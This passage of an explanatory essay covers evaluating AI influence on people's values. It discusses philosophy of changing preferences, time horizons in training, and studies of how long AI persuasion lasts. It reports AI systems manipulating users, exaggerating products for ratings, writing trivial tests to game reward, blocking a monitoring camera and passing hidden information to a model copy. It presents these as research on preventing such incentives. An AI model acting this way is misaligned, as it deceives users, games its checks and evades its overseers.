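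But ignoring past desires also causes problems. Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food would lapse as soon as she needed it, and a system could cancel any inconvenient wish by making the person lose it. Parfit's distinction between conditional and unconditional desires helps separate such cases from ordinary requests. Someone who asks for coffee at four o'clock normally assumes they will still want it then, whereas Alice assumes she will have changed her mind. An assistant could ask people which kind of desire they have, but their answers wouldn't settle whether the earlier self has the right to bind the later one.

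Another answer, which Pettigrew (2018) defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to treat oneself as a collective of selves and choose by a weighted average of their values. For example, someone's present values may favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent favour adopting a child. Pettigrew rejects three alternatives: that people's basic values never really change, that people can rank their possible sets of values by some higher standard, and that each person has one true set.

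In the student's case, the advice scores −0.2 by the earlier standards and +0.3 by the later ones, so it counts as harmful only if the earlier standards get more than 60% of the weight. Justifying a particular set of weights is the hardest part of Pettigrew's approach, and much of the book is about it.

Averaging the ratings also requires one self's +10 to mean the same as another's. People disagree about whether such comparisons make sense, and selves whose ratings count would have reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary Bob could block his conversion by rating it more extremely, but believing Bob could respond in the same way, and they could keep escalating without end.

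The result also depends on which selves the collective includes. If only the selves that an option would bring about count, the option can win by creating selves who give high ratings. The intervention scored 185 this way, although both versions of the person opposed it. If every possible self has a fixed weight, an option that all of them oppose can't win, but selves who will never exist then influence the decision.

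L. A. Paul doubts that we can give our future lives such ratings at all. *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices, such as having a first child, that teach us what something is like and also change what we care about. We don't know beforehand what the new life will be like, so we can't use our own understanding to value it. Paul suggests asking instead whether we want to discover who we would become. The obvious objection is that we can ask people who have already made the choice. Their reports are imperfect evidence about any one person, but an evaluator scoring the effects of advice on thousands of users doesn't need to know what the experience will be like for each of them. The problem of whose values count remains, though, because parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by values that parenthood may have given them.

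### Improvement by small steps

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker avoids comparing the ratings of different selves. He counts one situation as better than another if what he calls an improvement path leads to it from the other. At each moment on such a path, the person likes their present situation at least as much as the one just before, by the preferences they have at that moment, and at some point they like it more. Suppose someone rates three ways of listening to music, and the ratings depend on what they are used to.

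| Used to | Pop only | Some jazz | Mostly jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop only | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Some jazz | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Mostly jazz | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A pop listener would refuse to switch directly to mostly jazz, but they would accept some jazz and, once used to that, would want more. Mostly jazz therefore ranks highest. Every comparison is within a single row, so a 6 in one row need not mean the same as a 6 in another.

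The ranking would make no sense if a series of improvements could lead back to its starting point. This can't happen if preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value something more, relative to the alternatives, once they are used to it. Von Weizsäcker proves that a consistent ranking then exists under some technical conditions. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) makes the stronger claim that judging people's welfare is possible "if and only if" preferences adapt in this way.

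Derek's preferences do the opposite. Becoming a poet is an improvement by his ambitious values, and giving it up is an improvement by the values he has as a poet. If his ambition then returns, he is back where he started after two improvements, and the theory can't rank his options.

The main objection is that adapting to something doesn't make it good. If we relabel the three columns as no cigarettes, one a day and twenty a day, and keep the same numbers, twenty a day ranks highest. Vanberg makes this point with alcohol and tobacco in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, and also warns that the ranking could justify coercion. If the end of the path is better, a policy maker might force people straight to it, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Someone who mainly cares about freedom could instead let people choose at every step, and wouldn't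 need a ranking.

The smoker is also an example of value drift, a gradual change in someone's values, whether or not anyone would endorse it. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to commit murder. He might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would be almost as peaceful as before. But each time the offer is repeated, his objections are slightly weaker. He may approve of every pill and still end up as someone the original Gandhi would have done anything to avoid becoming. An auditor who compares each step only with the one before will miss this change, just as the stepwise baseline misses harm that builds up slowly.

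People's values also drift without AI, through age, work and friendships. Comparing a user with how they would have developed without an assistant separates the assistant's influence from these others, but doesn't show whether the changes from either source are welcome. Preventing all drift would hold people to their initial values for life.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

How a change in values comes about may be a better guide to whether it is acceptable than the values before or after it. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by the process of change, whatever the merits of the new values, and gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens for weeks until he appreciates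 it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches a long series of jazz videos that a recommender system picked.

All three end up with the same taste, but Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel chose the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. The numbers for Bob and Diana don't include this kind of information. If Diana signed up for the nudges and can turn them off, she is in a similar position to Daniel.

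Education is a hard test for this account. Young children don't choose to go to school, can't leave, and acquire values there that they never asked for. A strict requirement of self-determination would make most upbringing illegitimate. It seems better to ask how the process affects a person's ability to change course later. Good teaching leaves pupils more able to question what they learned, including the school's values, while indoctrination leaves them less able. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases for further work.

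Therapy fits more easily because a patient who agrees to resist a compulsion for a minute has chosen the treatment and can stop. But some changes only work if stopping is difficult, as when someone who is quitting smoking gives all their cigarettes to a friend. Alice's request to her assistant was this kind of commitment. If people must always be able to reverse course immediately, they lose a useful way of directing their own development. Informed choice has limits too, because a patient who starts taking an antidepressant can't fully foresee how it will affect what they care about.

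A person can be manipulated even when they are free to stop. Alice could have closed the app at any time, but she didn't know that the assistant's reassurance was weakening her concern for her health. One check is whether the method would still work if the system explained it. An assistant that said "I'll remind you of your goals when you order food" could probably still influence her that way, but one that said "I'll calm your worries because that makes you easier to satisfy" probably couldn't.

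A test of process will also reject some changes that would turn out well. Ammann accepts, for instance, that it would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. This seems acceptable, since a system allowed to change people's values whenever it expects good results would need far more trust than any current system has earned.

An evaluator could choose whose values to use in a score based on whether the change in values was legitimate. If the student came to care less about independent views after discussing the question with friends, the evaluator could judge each week by the student's standards at the time, which gives +0.1. If the concern faded only because the assistant always had a verdict ready, the evaluator could keep the original standards, which give −0.2. An evaluator can often examine the process as it happens, without waiting years to see how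 someone's values turn out. But many users of recommender systems and chatbots are in Finley's position, and evaluators may well disagree about them.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to give their models some guidance on whose values to judge by. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Another of the five values is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand,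 choose and act for themselves. Minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, so the horizon depends on what a model can predict rather than on a particular date.

The emphasis on agency favours helping the student think rather than giving them a verdict. Alice's case is less clear, because being faithful to her intent could mean either ordering the fast food or refusing to. The revised Spec also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. A memory of Alice's first request shows what she wanted at the time, but the assistant still needs a reason to prioritise either that request or her latest one.

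In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for example, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

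This objective comes closer than Carroll and colleagues' others to judging by values the designer has chosen, which here are the values the person would have after reflection. It works well when someone's reflective views are stable. But reflection starts from the values a person already has, and an assistant may have changed those. On reflection, Alice would have rejected her assistant's approach before the assistant soothed her worries, but she might sincerely endorse it afterwards.

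## How the horizon shapes incentives to influence people

A score's time horizon determines which of an action's effects count. When a developer trains a system on the score, the horizon also affects which kinds of influence on people the system is rewarded for.

Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it changes how people's values develop, compared with a system that does nothing. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have the incentive without any plan to change anyone. The relevant horizon is the number of steps whose rewards are added up to evaluate an action in training.

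### Three effects of a longer horizon

Wearing down a firm conviction might take twenty conversations. A system that trains on ten conversations at a time can't complete this, so training can't reward it. A longer horizon makes such slow plans possible while leaving quicker ones available. Carroll and colleagues describe two further effects, which concern whether influence is worthwhile once it is possible.

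A longer horizon can make slow influence worthwhile. If each step's score is Bob's own rating at the time, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 once and then 100 a step, while leaving him alone scores 10 a step.

| Horizon (steps) | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Converting Bob earns less total reward than not converting him if the horizon is one or two steps, and more if it is three or longer. If the developer instead discounts rewards over an endless future, converting him earns more whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55, an effective horizon of only about 2.2 steps.

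The student's assistant could face the same trade-off more gradually. Suppose each verdict is worth −0.2 while the student still cares about independent views, the student stops caring after three verdicts, and each later verdict is worth +0.3. Asking questions is worth 0.1 each time. Over seven dilemmas, questions total 0.7 and verdicts total 0.6. Over eight or more, verdicts have the higher total.

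A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence people, because it takes later losses into account. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a trusting user clicks on a misleading headline but is then disillusioned, so later recommendations earn less reward. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to every trusting user, while one that looks two or more steps ahead and replans at every step always shows real news.

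Some made-up figures show why. Suppose a trusting user is worth 2 when shown real news and 3 when shown clickbait, but clickbait leaves them disillusioned. A disillusioned user is worth 0.5 for news, which restores their trust, and nothing for more clickbait. Over one step, clickbait earns more. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 3.5, while showing news first and clickbait second earns 5. If the task has a fixed last step, the system will end with clickbait, because there is no later step in which the lost trust could reduce its reward.

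YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its tests succeeded. They warn, however, that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict users, which takes too long to be rewarded under a short horizon. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction may therefore bring back clickbait.

### Influence that pays only at middle horizons

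The second and third effects can apply to the same kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which doing nothing brings a reward of 1 per step. Influence brings a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative.

| Horizon (steps) | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
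| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is best only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested the system at 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence people and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one. They consider such alternation very unlikely in practice, but a single range like the one in the table is easy to imagine for any habit that people enjoy for a while and then tire of.

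### When a long horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always gives a system an incentive to influence a person's values. They consider a person who has two possible sets of values and starts with the first. Only a particular action by the system can switch the person to the second set, and nothing can switch them back. The setting is deterministic, with finitely many states and actions, and the system's score for each step is the person's rating at the time. If the system can get a higher long-run average rating after the switch than it ever could without it, then for any long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the switch.

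The proof works because a fixed advantage per step eventually outweighs any one-time loss. If Bob, once converted, rated conspiracy theories at +11 instead of +100, converting him would gain only 1 per step over leaving him alone. It would still come out ahead, but that would take 112 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he returns to his ordinary views whenever the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same.

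The theorem doesn't specify how long a horizon is "long enough", and it could be longer than any system's training. The theorem also applies to undiscounted sums. With a fixed discount factor, a small advantage may never make up for earlier losses. For the +11 version of Bob, γ would have to exceed about 0.991, so a developer who used 0.99 would avoid the incentive. The theorem doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a long horizon favours nudging Diana as much as converting Bob. Finally, it concerns the best policy, which a real training run may not find.

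### The case for short horizons

If long horizons reward slow influence, an obvious remedy is to train systems to optimize only for the current step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain the reasoning in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. Changing the users improves only later predictions, so a system that learns from the current step alone gains nothing by it. This training hides the incentive from the system but does not remove it.

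Setting the discount factor γ to 0 is not always enough to keep an agent's incentive to influence later rewards hidden. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's reward by half a point now and lowers it by a full point in the next round. A short-sighted agent should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that the agent is responding to later rewards. Agents given ordinary training with γ = 0 passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time and were copied, so large populations often ended up cooperating.

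Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed even without this selection. With γ = 0, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−0.5). Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round.

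Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in this simulation.

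The same kind of selection could happen outside a laboratory. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot on single replies and releases whichever version keeps the most users for a month. Although the training horizon is one reply, the company is selecting over a month, and this can favour a version that influences users in ways that training did not reward.

### Influence within a single step

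A short horizon can't remove the incentive to influence people when that influence raises the reward immediately. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* how to read a system's incentives from a diagram of what causes what. Under a criterion that Everitt and others published in 2021, a system that makes a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. Suppose a system is rewarded for clicks, and a post it shows changes a reader's opinion, which makes the reader click. This chain fits into one step, so even the shortest horizon includes it.

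*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to change people's preferences without shortening the horizon. The method calculates the reward as though those preferences had developed as they would under some default behaviour. The system can still look far ahead for other purposes, but it earns no reward for what it achieves by changing preferences.

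One example of the new method involves a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. An agent trained with the new method takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender could respond to changes in someone's taste without being rewarded for causing them.

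Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Users' preferences still changed, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users always grew to like what they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence does little harm, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues count accidental influence as part of the incentive.

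The two sides of this dispute were mostly discussing different kinds of influence. Short horizons help prevent influence that is rewarded later, provided nothing else in the training process selects for it. They don't help prevent flattery or clickbait, which are rewarded immediately.

### The evaluator's horizon and the system's

"Horizon" can refer to two things in training. The evaluator's horizon is how far ahead the evaluator considers effects when setting the reward for a single step. The system's horizon is how many later rewards training adds to that step's reward. The two can differ. For example, a developer could reward the student's assistant for one reply at a time, but base each reward on the reply's expected effect over six weeks. The verdict would then receive −0.2 instead of +0.3, and the assistant would have a reason to avoid it without planning beyond its own reply.

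The separation can fail if the rewards come from measured outcomes. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. YouTube's system worked roughly like this in 2016. Session length also depends on later recommendations. Each time the company retrains the predictor on new sessions, it learns how long sessions last after each choice under the latest policy, and the next policy improves on that one. If the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour stays stable, repeated retraining arrives at the same policy as planning over the whole session, so the system's effective horizon is the session even though it picks one video at a time.

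### Feedback after the outcome

Extending only the evaluator's horizon can make a large difference. Marklund and Van Roy argued that people who rate a fragment of behaviour also consider what they expect to happen next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an AI system can influence those expectations. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's merits gets a good rating from a customer who hasn't used the product yet. They propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Predicting the outcome without using the assistant's claims removes the assistant's reason to exaggerate, even if the prediction is sometimes wrong.

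Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on products, restaurants and university courses, while a larger model simulated the users and judges. In the shopping task, a user who bought nothing scored 0 and one who bought an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable item. When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, but both rose when it trained on ratings given in hindsight.

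They then tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people, 100 per assistant. Participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
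| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had little reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that later feedback helps when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a television has the right resolution. But the "long term" in this study was the time it took to reveal that fact, and the customers' requirement did not change. If the advice had changed what the customers wanted, they would have based their second rating on their new preferences, as Alice would.

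### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted system

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the separation furthest. Its system optimises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The system can still follow long plans if the overseer approves of each step. It gains nothing from a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer but set up a large undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later ones.

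In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests because these were easy to pass. It collected high rewards for code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The short-sighted version was rewarded in the same way at each step, but the reward for the code no longer affected how it wrote the tests, and it wrote better code despite earning less reward.

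Another experiment varied the system's horizon directly. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn 2 points. Each step subtracts 0.01 points, so blocking the camera gives a higher score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating in a middle range of horizons.

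The overseer's approval must be a forecast. In an experiment on screening applications, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result when an unchanging copy of the model finished the task. The system learned to pass hidden information to the copy, and the cheating returned. They are therefore wary of hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues use. They recommend relying on foresight and addressing one-step problems such as sycophancy, which their own method can't solve, by other means.

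Liang and colleagues' method deals with a customer who is misled in one conversation, while Farquhar and colleagues' deals with a plan spread over several steps. Neither set of experiments tested influence on people's values, so applying the results to assistants like Alice's is extrapolation.

### Rewards from simulated conversations

A longer horizon can also make an assistant more useful. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observe that rewarding each reply on its own discourages clarifying questions, because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. They instead simulate how the conversation might continue for up to three more turns after each reply, and reward the reply according to the whole conversation. The reward combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

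Wu and colleagues compared their trained model with the same small model instructed to ask questions, using three simulated tasks. The trained model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the instructed model, and scored 0.92 for interactivity on document editing, compared with 0.62. Looking more turns ahead generally improved the results on document editing. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

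This favours an assistant that asks the student questions over one that gives a verdict, but the horizon still ends with the conversation. The simulated users also had fixed goals, so an assistant couldn't raise its score for task success by changing what they wanted. That is a useful protection in training, but it also means the simulation can't show whether real users' goals would change. The engagement part of the reward lacks this protection. A developer who extended its horizon from three turns to three months would reward the assistant for keeping people engaged, and Carroll and colleagues' second effect would then apply.

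### What separate horizons cost

A short-sighted system relies entirely on its evaluator to forecast the long-term effects of its actions. If the overseer wrongly thinks that verdicts help students, the assistant will keep giving them, since the bad weeks that follow never affect its reward. The developer could compare the overseer's approvals with what happened to students and correct the overseer. But if this correction becomes a regular, automatic part of training, approval depends on outcomes again, and the system may learn to exploit them.

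The system also can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system that needed human approval for each move would probably never have learned it. In early 2025, they thought this drawback too serious for the systems then in use and proposed the method for much more capable ones. The drawback seems easier to accept for advice that could change someone's values, because few people would want an assistant to reshape their values through a plan nobody understood.

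Giving both the evaluator and the system a long horizon keeps both problems and adds a third. If each reward already includes a forecast of later effects, a system that also adds up later rewards counts those effects twice, as the agent in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example did. An agent that considered only the reward for its next move would have left the stepping stone for the goal, which had the larger reward.

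## How long measured effects of AI on beliefs and values last

A horizon should cover an effect for as long as it lasts, which researchers can find out most directly by measuring people again later. In a typical experiment, they ask people for an opinion, randomly assign some to a conversation with an AI and the rest to a different conversation or none, then ask again immediately afterwards and weeks or months later. The useful number is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the last measurement.

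Effects on beliefs, attitudes, values and habits may fade at different speeds, so it matters which of them researchers measure. A belief is something a person takes to be true. An attitude is being for or against something in particular, such as a tax. A value is a broad priority, such as achievement or tradition, that guides choices in many situations. A habit is something people keep doing, such as asking a chatbot before they decide.

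### Beliefs and political attitudes

The best evidence for lasting effects comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory each had named by about 20% on average. Roughly 2,200 Americans took part, and the comparison group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The reduction had not shrunk two months later.

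*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the immediate part of the experiment with a newer model. People again became much less confident in their theory after discussing it with the AI, and a single message that the AI tailored to them also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. These experiments had no later follow-up, so the evidence on duration still comes from the 2024 study.

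Effects on political attitudes seem to fade much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a position on a British political issue. In the first of their three experiments, which had 29,560 participants, they contacted people again after a month. Measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT‑4o remained.

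The longest follow-up of this kind is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a policy with either an AI or a human persuader, while a comparison group had a non-political chat with an AI. About 69% of participants (2,782 people) rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

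In another experiment in the same series, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new bonus, and the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered the follow-ups in advance. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and adjusting for dropouts didn't change the AI's lead over humans in changing attitudes.

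It isn't clear why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed while political attitudes mostly returned to where they started. The AI relied on facts in both cases, so the style of argument probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people keep hearing the other side on subjects such as immigration but seldom come across new evidence for an old conspiracy theory. No experiment has directly compared conspiracy beliefs with political attitudes, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a rate of decay measured for one kind of opinion applies to another.

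### Moral judgements

Two small experiments followed people's moral views for two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven of them returned after 14 to 16 days.

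Among people whom the chatbot had urged to be more lenient, the effect lasted for the two weeks but didn't grow, although Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger. The average rating had fallen by 0.50 points on a nine-point scale just after the conversation and by 0.67 at the follow-up, but ratings of the acts in the comparison condition had also drifted down by then. After subtracting that drift, the effect is 0.47 points on both dates. Ratings in the stricter direction rose further, but only 26 people contributed to that result and the rise was not statistically significant.

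The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was above the middle and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second asking even if nobody argues, which could explain the measured change, though Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out. Despite the word "values" in their title, they measured judgements of particular acts, and people rated the same acts each time.

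Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used 20 dilemmas to estimate how strongly each person was inclined to follow moral rules and how strongly to seek the best overall outcome. A week after a first test, 124 people discussed all 20 dilemmas with either a chatbot that argued from rules or one that argued from outcomes. Each chatbot moved people towards its own approach, and two weeks later both groups were still closer to their chatbot's approach than they had been at the start.

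The experiment had no untreated group, so the clearest measure is the gap between the two groups. The gap in rule-following fell from 0.90 standard deviations just after the conversations to 0.53 two weeks later, which left about 59% of it. The gap in outcome-seeking fell from 0.98 to 0.73, which left about 74%. Lyu and colleagues call the effect on outcome-seeking stable because its decline within the group was not statistically significant. But with 64 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

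A two-week follow-up is also a weak test of whether an effect will last. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 study of political attitudes, about 65% should remain after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues' figures are close to that, so the moral shifts could have been fading as fast as the political ones.

The same problem affects a more encouraging result. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that guided reflection with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, in an experiment with 400 participants. The whole effect was still there after 14 days. But the margin of error runs from about half the effect to one and a half times as much, so the effect could have fallen to 65% of its original size.

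### Values as such

Few experiments measure values themselves. According to Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, earlier research has mostly examined what people think, say or write about a particular issue. Their experiment used an established questionnaire in which people rate how similar they are to the person in each short description. The questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to personal aims, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

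The 200 American participants advised strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they filled in part of the questionnaire. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

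Compared with reading the summary, the conversations moved people's priorities towards personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero. The third round took only about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities that are active while someone makes a decision from the person's underlying ranking of values, which normally changes over years. They seem to have changed only the active priorities. A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes an irreversible decision during those few minutes. The result doesn't rule out a lasting effect on values from conversations with an AI, because these models were meant to be neutral. The researchers cite a 30-minute exercise without AI that deliberately targeted people's values and still had a detectable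 effect four weeks later.

The table compares the experiments that tested people again after a single conversation or session.

| Study | Outcome | People | Compared with | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | 29,560 at the start | No persuasive conversation | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political attitudes | 2,782 | Non-political chat | 5–10 months | 14% |
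| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of particular acts | 47 | Non-moral chat | 14–16 days | About 100% (leniency) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral inclinations | 124 | The opposite chatbot | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 400 | Control group | 14 days | About 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | 200 | Fixed AI text | Minutes | About none |

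### Repeated use

Most people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly, so the effect of one conversation may be a poor guide to the overall effect. Suppose that every conversation has the same effect, that effects add up, and that 40% of each is left after a month. With one conversation a month, the combined effect would settle between 0.67 and 1.67 times the effect of a single conversation for as long as the person continued. The horizon would then depend mostly on how long people keep using the system. It is unknown whether effects do add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list this as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discuss the same topic with an AI over four weeks, could help answer it.

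The largest trial of repeated use concerns attachment to AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how friendly and relationship-seeking a language model's replies were. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

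At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the lead was only 4 points. People also became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After four weeks, those versions had raised people's wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points, with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. A developer who relied on ratings of the first conversation would have overestimated the versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

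In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship or their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. In the four-week trial, those beliefs had shifted by about 5 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such beliefs change only with repetition. They may be right, but the people in the four-week trial had also talked to the AI far more recently when they answered. Questioning them again a month after their last conversation would be a fairer test, and would also show whether the attachment lasts.

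*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or by voice. Loneliness fell slightly on average, and so did the time people spent with others. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, and those becoming lonelier may have used it more. This trial also had no follow-up after the period of chatbot use.

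*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the characters for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The survey had no randomly chosen comparison group, and almost two thirds of the original users didn't return. The paper adjusts statistically for the dropouts, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who left.

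### Users who hand over value judgements

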